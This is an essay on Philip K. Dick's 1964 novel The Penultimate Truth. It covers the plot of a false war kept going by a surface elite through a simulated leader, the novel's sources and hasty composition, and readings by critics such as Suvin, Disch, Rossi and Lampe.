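# Philip K. Dick's The Penultimate Truth as a parable of deception and lock-in

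## What happens in The Penultimate Truth, and how did Dick come to write it?

*The Penultimate Truth* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick, which Belmont Books of New York published as a fifty-cent paperback in September 1964. It is set in 2025, when most people live underground and build robots for a world war they believe is still being fought on the surface. The war ended thirteen years earlier, but a small class living on enormous private estates on the surface keeps this secret from everyone else.

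Dick (1928–1982) wrote more than forty novels, many of them about people who discover that their world is fake. The year before *The Penultimate Truth* appeared, he won the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction, for *The Man in the High Castle*, a novel set in an America occupied by Germany and Japan.

The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg outlined the history of the novel's world in his April 1965 review for *Amazing*, reprinted in *Book Reviews from the SF Press*. Fifteen years before the story opens, with atomic war threatening, the authorities moved most of the world's population into underground factory shelters called "ant tanks". Two years of fighting between the Western bloc, Wes-Dem, and the Soviet-led bloc, Pac-Peop, then devastated much of the surface. The radiation has since died down in most places, but the people in the tanks, known as tankers, don't know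 that. They keep building "leadies", the robots that are supposed to be doing the fighting.

The leadies actually go to the estates, where they work as servants and guards. The ruling groups of the two blocs are no longer enemies and maintain the lie together. They do this mainly through Talbot Yancy, the wartime leader who appears on the tankers' screens to report fresh destruction and call for more production. Yancy is a simulacrum, Dick's word for a machine made to pass as a person, and propagandists known as Yance-men write his speeches. An old man named Stanton Brose heads the system.

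### The plot

Dick tells the story through one man who lives underground and one who lives on the surface. Nicholas St. James is the elected president of the Tom Mix tank. His chief mechanic, Maury Souza, dies of a pancreatic disease, and the tank's doctor, Carol Tigh, freezes the body at once so that she can revive him if somebody finds an artificial pancreas. The tank badly needs Souza, because the authorities may dissolve it if it misses its production quota. It has no hope of getting the organ through official channels, so a committee of residents collects money, starts digging a tunnel and tells Nicholas to go up and find a pancreas himself. They back the request with the threat of a bomb. He finishes the tunnel, expecting to come out among plague, radiation and battling robots.

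Nicholas comes out on the land of David Lantano, a Yance-man. Two leadies seize him, seal the tunnel and are about to kill him when a man who looks like Talbot Yancy destroys them. Nicholas reaches the ruins of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and meets people who have already left their own tanks. They tell him the war is over. Some of the ground is still radioactive, but the continuous battlefield shown in the broadcasts does not exist. Lantano later takes him to his villa and offers to help him get the pancreas.

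The man from above is Joseph Adams, a Yance-man who composes Yancy's speeches with a rhetorizor, a machine that turns a few typed words into speech text. He is unhappy in his work. Silverberg described the whole surface elite as tormented by guilt. The critic Darko Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, quotes Adams thinking that "there is a stigma on us, a mark" and takes the line as a sign of how badly Dick's characters want to escape their society. Adams still accepts a special assignment from Brose.

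The target of the assignment is Louis Runcible, a developer who houses former tankers in large apartment blocks. His tenants remain confined there, so he is part of the arrangement, but Brose suspects him of telling the tankers still underground that the war has ended, and wants to ruin him. Brose plans to plant counterfeit alien weapons and remains under Runcible's building site in Utah, using a "time scoop" that deposits them centuries in the past. He expects Runcible to hide the discovery, which would give the authorities grounds to imprison him and confiscate everything he owns. Adams's friend Verne Lindblom makes the objects, and Adams is to write bogus scientific articles that make them look important.

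The scheme goes wrong almost immediately. Somebody kills Robert Hig, Brose's agent at the site, just after he uncovers one of the planted pieces, and the machinery destroys the piece when digging resumes. Then an assassination machine left over from the war kills Lindblom and leaves false clues around the body that point to Brose. The investigator Webster Foote works out that the machine fabricated them, but Adams, who has been wondering whether to warn Runcible, concludes that Brose is killing everyone who worked on the fraud. He runs to Lantano for protection. Foote's inquiries lead him to the same villa, where Nicholas is still hoping for a pancreas, and this brings the novel's two plotlines together.

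Dick makes Lantano a Cherokee born in the fifteenth century who acquired time-travel technology through the objects that the time scoop sent back. His physical age rises and falls, and in his older phases he looks like Talbot Yancy, which explains why Nicholas's rescuer looked like Yancy. Lantano thus got the technology through Brose's forgery, and he now plans to remove Brose and then play Yancy himself.

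Lantano, Foote and Adams agree on how to kill Brose. He keeps away from Lantano but does visit Adams's office in New York, so they will install a dart weapon there and wait. Adams doesn't know that Lantano committed both murders. Lantano privately admits to Foote that he killed Hig to protect Runcible, and Lindblom to persuade Adams that Brose had to be killed.

Nicholas, meanwhile, uses information from Foote, and equipment and leadies from Lantano, to find a buried medical depot, where he takes the artificial pancreas he came for. Adams has by now realised who murdered his friend, and he abandons the plot. When Foote's guards threaten to force him on to New York, he signals his own leadies to kill them. He then joins Nicholas and hides in the Tom Mix tank, where Carol Tigh implants the pancreas and brings Souza back to life. A Yancy broadcast then announces that the war has ended.

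### How Dick wrote it

Dick had used nearly all of these ideas before 1964. The novelist Thomas M. Disch, who wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition, described the book as a splice of two short stories from Dick's apprentice years. The underground factories, the robots and the false war came from "The Defenders" (1953), while the leader and the men who script him came from "The Mold of Yancy" (1955).

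Dick's working title for the novel, *In the Mold of Yancy*, recalls the second of these. According to The World Dick Made's *The Mold of Yancy*, the story is set in a colony on Jupiter's moon Callisto, where broadcasts of homespun advice from John Yancy have made the population docile. State-controlled advertising men invented Yancy to get the public used to the idea that most wars are bad but some are just, because the government is preparing for war against neighbouring Ganymede. An investigator called Taverner uncovers this with help from a disaffected Yance-man, and the authorities on Earth take over the broadcasts and use them to encourage independent thought. Dick left out this rescue when he moved Yancy into the novel, where both halves of the world are in on the lie and nobody outside it has the power to step in.

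Dick took other parts of the novel from earlier work. "The Unreconstructed M" (1957) is about a machine that kills and leaves misleading evidence, like the one that murders Lindblom. The planted relics come from *The Man Whose Teeth Were All Exactly Alike*, a realistic novel that Dick wrote in 1960 and could not sell. As Douglas Mackey outlines it in the fan magazine *PKD Otaku*, a feud between neighbours in rural California leads to a fake archaeological find, and the victim, Leo Runcible, turns out to be the one person of integrity in the book. Dick reused the trick and the surname in *The Penultimate Truth*, and kept some of his sympathy for the victim.

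He put all this together quickly. In the same issue of PKD Otaku, from 2017, Frank Bertrand gives the dates on which Dick's agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received his work. The outline of *The Penultimate Truth* arrived on 18 March 1964, together with the finished manuscript of another novel, *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*. The manuscript of *The Penultimate Truth* followed on 12 May, just under eight weeks later. Bertrand thinks Dick was also working on two other novels in those weeks. Dick had filed for divorce on 9 March. Disch believed the writing itself took two weeks. The novel contains at least one private joke, which is that the agency from which the Yance-men run the deception has its offices at Scott Meredith's address, 580 Fifth Avenue, New York.

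Dick explained the political idea behind the book in the story notes to *The Golden Man*, a 1980 collection. In the entry on *The Mold Of Yancy* he wrote that he had "obviously" modelled Yancy on President Eisenhower. As he remembered it, people in those years worried about conformity and feared that the whole country was turning into one person and his copies. He liked "the part where everything the government tells you is a lie" enough to carry it over into the novel. He added that he still believed it, and that Watergate had confirmed it.

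That thesis is much cruder than the novel's plot, and Dick's later comments are not a very safe guide to the book. In 1978 an interviewer asked him whether visits from FBI agents had anything to do with a burglary at his house seven years earlier. Dick wondered aloud whether his novel about a phony war had come too close to some truth, and he described it as a story in which Americans and Russians get above ground and become friends. That happens in "The Defenders", not in *The Penultimate Truth*. His opinion of the book's quality also varied. In 1968 he listed it among the few of his novels he would want to survive a third world war. He told his biographer Gregg Rickman that he had once written 1,200 pages in six weeks, and said of the results, "They are just not good books because I was writing much too fast".

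### What critics made of its construction

Silverberg noticed the haste in 1965 and mostly forgave it. He found the prose "often clotted and lumpy" but thought its breathlessness carried the reader along, and he recommended the novel without reservation. He thought the tension came equally from the situation in the tanks and the rivalries among the people on the surface, and he admired how Dick built it by moving between characters.

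Later critics wanted to cut those rivalries. Suvin, writing ten years later in *Science Fiction Studies*, divided the novel into a ruling-class plot and a subterranean one, and regretted the first. The ruling-class plot centres, "alas", on an immortal like those in A. E. van Vogt's pulp adventures (he evidently means Lantano), and borrows its intrigue from van Vogt's *The House That Stood Still* (1950). Suvin thought this plot marred "one of Dick's potentially most interesting books".

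Suvin's liking for the other plot follows from his broader view that Dick's real heroes are small people who make or mend things, and that Dick's characters grow less human as they gain power. Nicholas fits because his creativity is political. He is the elected head of an oppressed community, and he persists until he has secured the rights of one endangered member. The Yance-men are the opposite, wordsmiths who have given up their own work to serve a political machine. Suvin's example is Lindblom, but Lindblom builds props, and Adams, who writes with a rhetorizor, would have been a better example.

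Kim Stanley Robinson, later a well-known science fiction novelist, reached a similar verdict in his 1984 study of Dick's novels. He read the division between the workers below and the owners above as a political metaphor made literal, and he judged the turn to Lantano and time travel a structural flaw. He still thought the book important for understanding how Dick was working in 1964 and 1965. Disch also objected to the time travel, as well as to the feud between Brose and Runcible, and he blamed both weaknesses on how quickly Dick wrote the book. In a passage that PKD Otaku quotes, he noted that the official report on the Kennedy assassination came out in the same year as the novel and that "both were too hastily written".

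Readers can find the novel hard to follow. Brandy Turner told PKD Otaku that on a first reading she easily picked out the themes of oppression and official lying but kept losing the details. She immediately reread the book with a notepad and filled 85 pages, but felt that it still wasn't enough.

These flaws weaken some parts of the parable more than others. The underground story is already close to a parable: people work and obey because of what they see on a screen, and one of them climbs up and looks. Very little of that depends on Lantano, but the attempt to bring down Brose depends on him almost entirely, and he is a fifteenth-century Cherokee with a time machine, which no actual government has to deal with. It is therefore reasonable to take the novel seriously on how a false war might be kept going, and to be much more careful with what it seems to imply about how such an order falls.

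Still, Suvin's preferred version of the book would have lost something, because without the intrigue the liars would all be on one side and the honest people on the other. In Dick's version, the man who wants to overthrow Brose recruits his chief ally by murdering that ally's friend and letting a machine fake the evidence. He has no plan to abolish Talbot Yancy and wants to play the role himself.

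## How is the false war made believable?

The novel opens with Joseph Adams struggling to write one of Talbot Yancy's speeches. His bureau in Geneva has ordered one built around a squirrel. He types "squirrel" into his rhetorizor, which cost him fifteen thousand Wes-Dem dollars, and after two minutes of thought adds "smart".

Salon's *Philip K. Dick predicted ChatGPT and its grim ramifications* reprints much of the scene. The machine works through "a dozen drums of info-data" and starts reading a draft aloud through a two-inch speaker: "It is a wise old squirrel". When the draft credits nature for the squirrel's wisdom, Adams slaps the machine off. His visitor, Colleen Hackett, tells him he typed only two "semantic units" and should give it more. He types a deliberately absurd sentence, "The well-informed dead rat romped under the tongue-tied pink log", and gets a folksy tribute to what rats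 have done for cancer research. Then he tries "squirrel" with "genocide", and the draft opens like a comedian's routine, with a funny thing that happened on the way to the bank.

The rhetorizor seems to pick out a familiar noun, find a comfortable sentiment and drop everything awkward, including the word "genocide". That makes it a poor writing partner, but it suits the job, since Yancy's speeches have to keep people calm and at work. The review site Science Fiction Ruminations called the machine a useless relic that couldn't help with a hoax on this scale. But Adams doubts he could write the speech in his own words, because he is "hooked on it, now". He can still write without it, but he no longer trusts the result. According to Miller's Book Review's *Fake World*, he does write a speech by himself and is proud of it until a colleague outdoes him, after which he is too ashamed to use it.

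No tanker could expose Adams's speech about a wise squirrel as false, because it contains no claim about the war that anyone could check. Adams knows that the squirrels are dead. The pseudonymous Lord RC points out in PKD Otaku that the war killed them. At this stage the danger to the deception comes from the Yance-men, who know what the speeches are for.

### Yancy and the pictures

The finished text goes into the Yancy simulacrum, which delivers it on screen. (Salon calls Yancy holographic, but other accounts agree that he is a mechanical figure.) This lets any number of writers speak through one trusted face, without a human actor who might have second thoughts about the script.

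The critic Umberto Rossi, in *Science Fiction Studies* in 2002, grouped the novel with "The Mold of Yancy" and another of Dick's 1964 novels, *The Simulacra*. In all three, the people who hold power are, or appear to be, the people on the screen. In *The Penultimate Truth*, Yancy appears on screen and seems to hold power, but Brose actually holds it.

No tanker can ask to meet Yancy, which would be the obvious way to expose him. A careful viewer might still notice something odd, as one of Nicholas's neighbours in the tank has. He shows Nicholas evidence about Yancy that Miller's Book Review describes as "scant but puzzling". The evidence does little to prepare Nicholas for the surface, where a man with Yancy's face saves his life. To a tanker, that would look like proof that Yancy exists.

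Talk alone would probably not keep the tankers convinced for fifteen years, so a Californian firm called Lanferman Associates stages the destruction of whole cities on film. Lord RC compares the firm to a gigantic Hollywood. In one broadcast the tankers watch Detroit being destroyed, knowing that they will have to build more leadies as a result. A passage of the novel quoted in PKD Otaku describes the film being slowed slightly so that viewers can see a solid building turn to dust.

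Anyone who went to Detroit could tell that no missile had hit it that week. The tankers can't go there, and they can't ask about it because the cable from the government at Estes Park carries television in only one direction. They have to watch the broadcasts, and a political commissioner in each tank can arrest people who depart from Yancy's line.

The Italian critic Elena Ricci (2003) centred her reading of the novel on television. In her account, a privileged minority controls the people underground by shaping what they understand about the war and the surface.

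Dick himself tended to see words as the main means of deception. In a 1978 essay, "How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later", he wrote that "the basic tool for the manipulation of reality is the manipulation of words". He added that whoever controls what words mean controls the people who have to use them, and credited George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with making this clear.

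Patrick Clark, who edits PKD Otaku, replied in 2017 that this was Orwell's idea and that Dick's novel works on a different principle. Clark argued that words can describe reality but can't show it. The rulers on the surface show the tankers a false reality, and the tankers have to accept it because they have no other images to compare it with. As a real-life example, Clark cited the Vietnam War, in which he thought officials lost the public's trust once television pictures they didn't control contradicted what they were saying.

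Clark is right that the novel contains nothing like Newspeak, the language that Orwell's rulers design to make dissent impossible to express. The tankers would understand "the war is over", but they have never heard anybody say it. But Clark goes too far when he claims that the rulers "don't bother to manipulate words" and that the Yance-men's sole purpose is to show false images. The first Yance-man in the book spends the opening scene at a keyboard. And a film of a collapsing building doesn't establish which city it stood in, when it fell or who attacked it, so Yancy has to tell the viewers.

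The date is probably the most important thing he supplies, because much of what the tankers believe used to be true. Reviews from My Couch's *‘Penultimate Truth’ (1964) is like a PKD greatest hits album* calls these "kernels of truth" and counts the war itself and the remaining radiation among them. The rulers only had to keep reporting a real war after it had stopped.

### A false history of the earlier war

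The rulers also give a false account of the Second World War through two documentaries, one for each bloc, which Dick attributes to a German film-maker, Gottlieb Fischer. Reviews from My Couch says the false account also covers the First World War, and that people in both halves of the world end up believing their side won.

Science Fiction Ruminations reports that one of the films blames Britain for the war and claims that the Soviet Union was the real threat all along. The film also claims that Germany deliberately let the American and British troops land on D-Day and so helped to bring about its own defeat. This is presumably the Wes-Dem version, since the rulers of Pac-Peop would hardly show it to their own population.

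The documentary gives the current war a history. If the Soviet Union was already the true enemy in 1944, a fifteen-year war with it looks less surprising. The same review treats the documentary as one of the main tools for keeping the tankers underground. That seems too strong, because the pictures of burning cities do this more directly, but the documentary would make those pictures easier to accept.

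In principle, the forged history is the easiest part of the deception to expose. The Second World War left records and witnesses all over the world, and two viewers, one from each bloc, could discover the problem by comparing what they had been shown. By 2025, however, a soldier who was twenty on D-Day would be about a hundred, and the two populations are sealed off from each other under different continents, so only the archives remain as evidence. In a 1967 essay reprinted in PKD Otaku, the Australian critic Bruce Gillespie found most of the novel forgettable but was excited by its search through film files for the sources of the forged history.

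### Evidence for people who know better

The artifacts Brose plants on Runcible's land are meant for a different audience. People on the surface already know the war is over. They also have experts who can examine an object, so a convincing broadcast won't be enough.

Most forgers of antiquities have to make something new look old, and dating tests often catch them. Scientists exposed the Piltdown skull, a fake human ancestor, in 1953 partly by showing that the bones were far too young. The time scoop avoids this problem because it lets Lindblom's new objects age in the ground.

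Rossi argued in *The Twisted Worlds of Philip K. Dick* (2011) that this goes beyond ordinary forgery, because the time scoop manufactures authenticity. An ordinary forger makes false claims about the past without changing it, but Brose changes the history from which the evidence comes. His objects really have been underground for centuries, and an honest test of their time in the ground would confirm it.

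This is a good argument about the objects' age, but they are still not alien, because Lindblom made them. An expert might work that out from the materials or the workmanship. Even if no one did, people couldn't tell what a strange object in the ground was just by finding it, so Brose also needs Adams's articles. The scoop makes only the objects' age authentic, and the rest of the fraud depends on ordinary lying and on the silence of the few men who took part.

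Lantano supports Rossi's view better than the artifacts do. His time travel results from them, and an ordinary fake cannot have consequences before the forger makes it.

By contrast, the assassination machine that kills Lindblom leaves ordinary forged clues implicating Brose, and Foote sees through them. Recognising the forgery doesn't clear Brose, because it doesn't reveal who ordered it, and he might have arranged a crude attempt to frame himself in order to look like a victim. According to Reviews from My Couch, Brose appears to have done this so that Foote would rule him out, but Lantano in fact arranged the clues to create that impression.

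Up to this point, Foote's skill as an investigator works in Lantano's favour. An investigator who took the clues at face value would blame Brose, and so might one who realised they were planted and then asked who stood to gain. Finding the real murderer requires asking who would want both kinds of investigator to blame Brose.

### How much of the truth is left?

Kenneth Krabbenhoft (2000), in *Uses of Madness in Cervantes and Philip K. Dick*, held that the reality beneath the novel's deceptions is ultimately unambiguous. He distinguished the novel from other works by Dick in which madness leaves the reader unsure what is real. Rossi, however, thought Lantano and the time travel make it uncertain what has happened.

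The two critics are mostly talking about different parts of the book. In the novel the war is plainly over, and none of Lantano's travels change that. The blogger Daniel Jun Kim, quoted in PKD Otaku, similarly distinguished the stories in which Dick makes all of reality an illusion from this one, where the physical world is real and people have simply been told false things about their society.

Rossi's uncertainty about the distant past is justified. Once somebody owns a time scoop, a buried object's age no longer shows that people of that period made it, so a historian in Dick's world would have to doubt genuine finds as well as planted ones. The uncertainty also affects the struggle among the rulers, since much of what the reader learns about Lantano's past comes from Lantano.

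For the tankers, Krabbenhoft's reading matters more. There is a fact about the surface, and a tunnel is enough to discover it.

### Why the tankers are not fools

The tankers may not be very gullible, even though they have believed a false story for thirteen years and the truth is directly above their heads. D. Scott Apel, who interviewed Dick in the 1970s, pointed out in PKD Otaku that with a single newsfeed, they can only believe or disbelieve what they see. He added that they don't think to question the source until a few of them come across conflicting information. The novel describes the screen as "their sole window" on the world above.

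According to Reviews from My Couch, readers just have to grant Dick this monopoly on information for the sake of the story. Once they do, the tankers' belief follows naturally. Suppose a tanker is unsure whether the war is still going on or has ended and the government is lying about it. She then sees Detroit destroyed on television. She would expect to see this both if the war were real and if the government were running a competent hoax, so the broadcast gives her no reason to move towards either view.

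Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, puts the point exactly:

odds of war after the broadcast = odds of war before it × (chance of the broadcast if the war is real ÷ chance of the broadcast if it is a hoax)

If both chances are close to 1, their ratio is too, and the odds stay about where they were. A tanker who began at fifty to one in favour of the war would still be at about fifty to one after thirteen years of watching. She also had good reasons to begin there. She went underground because a war was coming, and then it came. A faked war would be strange, because it would require two governments to stop trying to destroy each other and then cooperate in deceiving their own populations.

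The tankers could mistake Yancy's speeches and the film of the ruined cities for independent evidence of the war. The two appear to support each other, but the same people send both down the same cable. A tanker who counted them separately would grow more certain every year, even though the broadcasts give her no good reason to be more confident than she was at the start.

A little information reaches the tankers by other routes. According to Lord RC, they hear rumours that other tanks have vanished and that military hospitals on the surface have spare organs. Both rumours fit a world at war, so they too give the tankers little reason to doubt that the war is real.

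The tankers could still go up and look, but the broadcasts make that appear suicidal. Besides radiation and fighting, the tankers have learned to fear the Bag Plague, which swells the victim's head until it pops, and the Stink of Shrink, which reduces it to the size of a marble. They also worry that contaminated material could come down into the tank, so anyone who opened a way to the surface might kill everyone below. Even someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the war was a hoax would be sensible to leave the hatch shut. The diseases are invented too, but people who believe in them won't go up to check whether the war is real.

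The people in the Tom Mix tank risk sending someone to the surface only when Souza's death makes staying put dangerous too. Even then, the committee sends Nicholas up to get a pancreas, and nobody asks him to find out whether the war is real.

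## Why does the deception last, and what ends it?

The tankers must meet a monthly quota of leadies under threat of dissolution, which gives them a reason to work even when they don't much believe in Talbot Yancy. Morale in the Tom Mix is low, as Lord RC notes in PKD Otaku, but the residents keep building leadies.

No single tank has much bargaining power. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Penultimate Truth*, there are 160,000 tanks with 1,500 people in each, or 240 million people in total. The rulers could dissolve the Tom Mix and hardly notice the lost production, but the tank would be in serious trouble if it lost one mechanic. A strike would hurt the rulers only if a great many tanks joined it, and the tanks can't use their one-way television cable to organise one.

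The historian Evan Lampe, also writing in PKD Otaku, compares the tankers' fear to an employee's fear of downsizing. The fear sets the tankers against each other. When the Tom Mix gets into trouble, its residents threaten their own elected president with a bomb instead of protesting to the government.

Each tank's political commissioner can arrest dissenters, and the law forbids anyone to go up to the surface. But nobody has to guard the hatch, because fear of the invented plagues is enough to keep people underground.

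### Control on the surface

Tankers who do get out may run into the leadies. Every Yance-man keeps a private troop of them on his estate, and one character says the owners live "Like Medieval kings". The tankers, who build the leadies, are supplying the guards that keep them off the land. The two leadies that catch Nicholas seal his tunnel before they try to kill him, which would have stopped anyone from following him and any news from getting back.

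Thousands of tankers have nevertheless reached the surface and survived. Fifty Books Project's *The Penultimate Truth by Philip K. Dick* (2025) describes their housing as "giant apartment-style prisons", while Reviews from My Couch mentions swimming pools and ping-pong tables. Both descriptions seem right, since Runcible's tenants live comfortably but can't leave. Others live in makeshift shelters in the ruins of Cheyenne, where the ground is still radioactive and, as Lampe points out, nobody else wants it.

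The rulers can tolerate all these people because none of them can go home to tell those still in the tanks that the war is over. People learn this only after they leave.

The Yance-men already know the truth, so Brose needs a different hold over them. He has a monopoly on artificial organs, or "artiforgs". He is 82, and The World Dick Made's *The Penultimate Truth* calls him "More artiforg than man". Science Fiction Ruminations says that he hoards the organs to replace his own. The hoard would presumably also keep the Yance-men in line, since any who hoped to reach old age would have to stay on good terms with him.

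In his 1967 essay, reprinted in PKD Otaku, Bruce Gillespie quotes a character who asks how such a decrepit man keeps his power. Gillespie complained that Dick "does not, or cannot, tell us". The organs are at least part of an answer, though Gillespie is right that Dick doesn't develop it.

The rulers of Pac-Peop have good reason not to expose Wes-Dem's lie, because their own lie is about the same war. If the Western tankers learned that the war was over, it would be hard to keep the Soviet tankers believing in it, and the rulers of Pac-Peop would lose their estates too. The two sides don't have to trust each other, because each can rely on the other's self-interest.

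### Where the order is weak

Miller's Book Review explains the deception by the rulers' need for people to build the robots that work on their estates. Lampe is less sure, because automatic machines do all the digging at Runcible's construction site, and he wonders whether the work underground has any purpose except to keep people under control. The tankers never try a general strike in the novel, but one could ruin the estates if the rulers depend on their labour. If the work serves only to control them, the rulers could survive a strike but would still need the strikers to stay underground, out of their parks.

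In the novel, two of the rulers' own controls cause the escape. Because Brose hoards artificial organs, the residents can't get a pancreas for Souza, their mechanic, and they need him to meet their quota. Without the quota, they would probably have mourned him and stayed underground.

The housing for escaped tankers creates another problem, because its developer, Runcible, has apartments to fill and stands to gain when more people escape. Brose only suspects him of telling tankers that the war is over, but Lampe treats this as fact and says that Runcible got rich by it.

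Miller's Book Review says that Brose's whole system collapses if enough refugees get out. That would take a very large number, because even ten thousand escaped tankers would be only one in 24,000, and the people still underground would know nothing about them. A single person who went back down and talked could do more damage. Brose fears that Runcible is sending word to the tanks, and Nicholas actually returns to one.

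The Yance-men are miserable. In a passage that Fifty Books Project quotes, Dick writes that they know they have done wrong and feel "not quite enough guilt" to kill Brose and let the tankers up, but enough to make their evenings "a thrashing agony of loneliness, emptiness". Their loneliness comes partly from the enormous private estates they have won, where they have no neighbours. Adams spends much of his time alone with robots.

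Frank Bertrand wrote an essay about this loneliness in PKD Otaku. Dick opens the novel with fog coming in from the Pacific towards Adams's library, and compares it to a second fog inside Adams, "called loneliness". Bertrand connected the passage with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whose work Dick knew. In 1953 she wrote that totalitarian rule "bases itself on loneliness", meaning the experience of not belonging to the world at all.

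Arendt was thinking chiefly of the people who live under such a regime, but the loneliest people in Dick's novel are among the rulers. The tankers have company, since they live 1,500 to a tank, hold elections and raise money to buy a pancreas for a man who has died.

Their guilt doesn't make them rebel. Adams turns against Brose only when he fears for his life, but his loneliness and fear then make him easy to recruit. Brose's other enemies include Lantano, who wants his position, and Foote, who runs an independent detective agency that owes Brose no loyalty. The character in Gillespie's quotation calls Brose "semi-senile", so his artificial organs evidently haven't prevented his mental decline.

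Brose's age is a much bigger problem for him than for the system, because the tankers have never heard of him. They know Yancy, a machine that needn't grow old, and whoever takes it over can carry on from the next broadcast.

### The announcement of peace

Nicholas and Adams are underground in the Tom Mix when the war officially ends. After a delay, Yancy appears on the screen, announces peace and promises a gradual return to the surface. He says nothing about the years of deception. The two men conclude that Brose is dead, but they don't know how he died or who now controls Yancy.

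Adams hopes that Foote and Runcible will be able to restrain Lantano. Soon, though, he is worrying, as a speechwriter would, that somebody will have to explain the surface to the tankers. They expect to find a ruined world, and they will come up to extensive forests and well-kept estates.

Nicholas intends to tell the tankers the truth. Adams says he will return to his estate and write a speech. Nicholas himself then suggests the authorities could say that radiation made it necessary to stay underground and that the imaginary war kept people from coming up too soon. Adams believes he can turn this sort of material into a persuasive explanation.

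He probably could. The radiation was real, and some of it is still there. The new story would also admit that the war was fake, which the tankers are likely to find out anyway, and would present the fraud as a kindness. As Lord RC notes, the elite already justify themselves in a similar way, by saying that they are preparing the surface for the tankers' return.

Nicholas tells Adams that he knows Adams can do it. Then, "to himself", he makes an exception, and the novel ends: "You're not going to. Because we will not allow you." John Fairchild compared several editions for PKD Otaku and found that two British ones print these last two sentences in italics, while some others do not. He reads them as Nicholas's thoughts. The words "to himself" support that reading even without the italics, so Adams never hears the refusal.

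### Has the order fallen?

There are good reasons to think the deception has ended or soon will. The tankers stayed underground because they believed the war was still going on, and the government has now dropped that claim. Brose is apparently dead. Once people start coming up, they can see the surface for themselves and learn from the tankers who escaped earlier how long the peace has lasted. Adams's new story will have to survive much more checking than the old one did. Nicholas knows the truth, and he is the elected leader of 1,500 people who have reason to trust him.

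But the old order still has much of its power and property. Yancy makes the announcement, so the tankers are still learning about the world from the same machine. They will return gradually, and the people who control Yancy will presumably set the pace. Nobody has given up an estate or a leady. The broadcast is also what one would expect if Lantano's plan had succeeded.

Adams's decision to write another speech is the best evidence that the rulers have only changed their story. He has lost his closest friend to this system, has fled from it and is sitting among the people it has cheated. He still volunteers, because the story has a gap of the kind he is used to filling.

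Gillespie found the ending inconclusive and unsatisfactory, and Dick's haste may be partly to blame. But haste alone doesn't explain why Dick followed the announcement of peace with a conversation about the next lie, since stopping at the announcement would have been quicker and given him a conventional happy ending.

The title also suggests this, since "penultimate" means last but one. The tankers now know that the war is over, but they haven't yet learned that their rulers knew it for thirteen years. The critic Zuzanna Gawrońska (2013) similarly reads the novel as a series of revelations in which the characters get closer to the truth but never learn all of it.

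Anyone who expects the order to fall therefore has to rely heavily on Nicholas. Suvin, who admired his persistence, would be willing to do so. He thought that Dick's heroes resist because of an ordinary human instinct to treat people as ends and not as means, and he listed Nicholas among the characters who are always "going to keep trying". On this view, Nicholas's last thought is a promise that he can be expected to keep.

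This kind of promise is new to Nicholas, though. When he went up to find a pancreas, persistence was enough because he could see when he had succeeded. Now he has to persuade people, and he can speak to only one tank while Yancy can reach 160,000. The novel supports the limited conclusion that the false war is over and that, by the last page, the people who profited from it have lost only Brose.

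### Permanent war and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

In his afterword, Disch read the apparently permanent war as a political order that the media sustain. He related it to Cold War nuclear fears and compared Dick's manufactured crisis with the one in *The Zap Gun*, another novel Dick was working on in 1964, in which the two blocs secretly agree to design weapons that don't work. Disch's reading explains the thirteen years of deception better than it explains the ending, in which the rulers cancel the war and seem to expect to stay in charge.

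Disch also compared the novel with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In Orwell's book, three superstates fight a war that none can win, and a forbidden treatise explains that the fighting keeps workers poor and obedient by using up what they produce. Dick's rulers are greedier and less wasteful. They tell the tankers that the leadies will be destroyed in battle, but they take the leadies home instead.

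In that respect, Dick's landowners resemble the rich capitalists and factory owners who run the dictatorship in Jack London's *The Iron Heel* (1908). Clark points out in PKD Otaku that Orwell had reviewed the novel. Clark doesn't know whether Dick had read it, but the landowners have more in common with London's capitalists than with Orwell's Party.

The critic Pedro B. Rey, writing in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* in 2004, considered *The Penultimate Truth* one of Dick's lesser works but thought it had become newly relevant. He contrasted its flexible system of control with the political order in Orwell. Orwell's Party can change enemies in the middle of a speech, but it then has to make everyone believe that the enemy was always the same, and it tortures people who remember otherwise. Dick's rulers can drop the war altogether and look for a good excuse. Rey also linked the novel's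 relevance to political representation and artificial life extension, of which Yancy and Brose, respectively, are obvious examples.

### Land, chains and necessity

Lampe focuses on what the rulers gain from the deception, which he says is land. He calls the plot "a real estate scam" and finds three kinds of modern city in it: gated communities on the estates, slums at Cheyenne, and suburbs in the tanks, whose residents know the world only through the media. He draws on the geographer David Harvey, who argues in *Rebel Cities* that urban development prices people out of their own communities. Lampe was also thinking of Taipei, where he lived and saw expensive new apartment buildings that were mostly dark at night.

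The suburb is the weakest of these comparisons, because the tanks are factories. Lampe himself offers a better one when he likens the tankers to factory workers in poor countries who supply richer countries. But his emphasis on property explains parts of the novel that otherwise seem unnecessary. Brose's absurd scheme with the alien relics, for example, is an attempt to confiscate a rival's land.

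Fifty Books Project also reads the novel as a story about land, but connects it to the American frontier. A Yance-man gets his estate by being the first to move into a radioactive area, much as settlers claimed land in Oklahoma. He would like to think the land is empty, but he knows thousands of people are working underneath it. Lantano, a Native American born centuries before any of these claims, makes the idea of empty land look even more foolish.

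Merritt Abrash's essay "Man Everywhere in Chains" takes its title from the opening of *The Social Contract* (1762), where Jean-Jacques Rousseau says that man is born free and is everywhere in chains. Abrash argued that the novel gives this idea a concrete form, and he contrasted the community in the tanks with the isolation of the elite. Rousseau's next sentence, which says that a man who thinks himself the master of others is a greater slave than they are, fits the Yance-men well.

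Abrash also related the deception to Rousseau's "general will", which is what a people wills for its common good. Rousseau thought that a people could be deceived about that good without being corrupt. The tankers are a clear case, because they work for what they think is everyone's survival, and Yancy has misinformed them about what survival requires.

Abrash also compares Lantano to Rousseau's Legislator, an exceptional outsider who gives a people its laws. Lantano is exceptional and an outsider, but Rousseau insisted that the Legislator must not also rule, and Lantano wants to rule.

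The novel refers explicitly to Rousseau, but Abrash acknowledged that the rest of the evidence for direct influence was inferential. He inquired and found no sign that Dick was particularly interested in Rousseau. Suvin independently described two of Dick's other novels from these years as Rousseauist, which makes the resemblance more interesting but doesn't show that Dick got the ideas from reading Rousseau.

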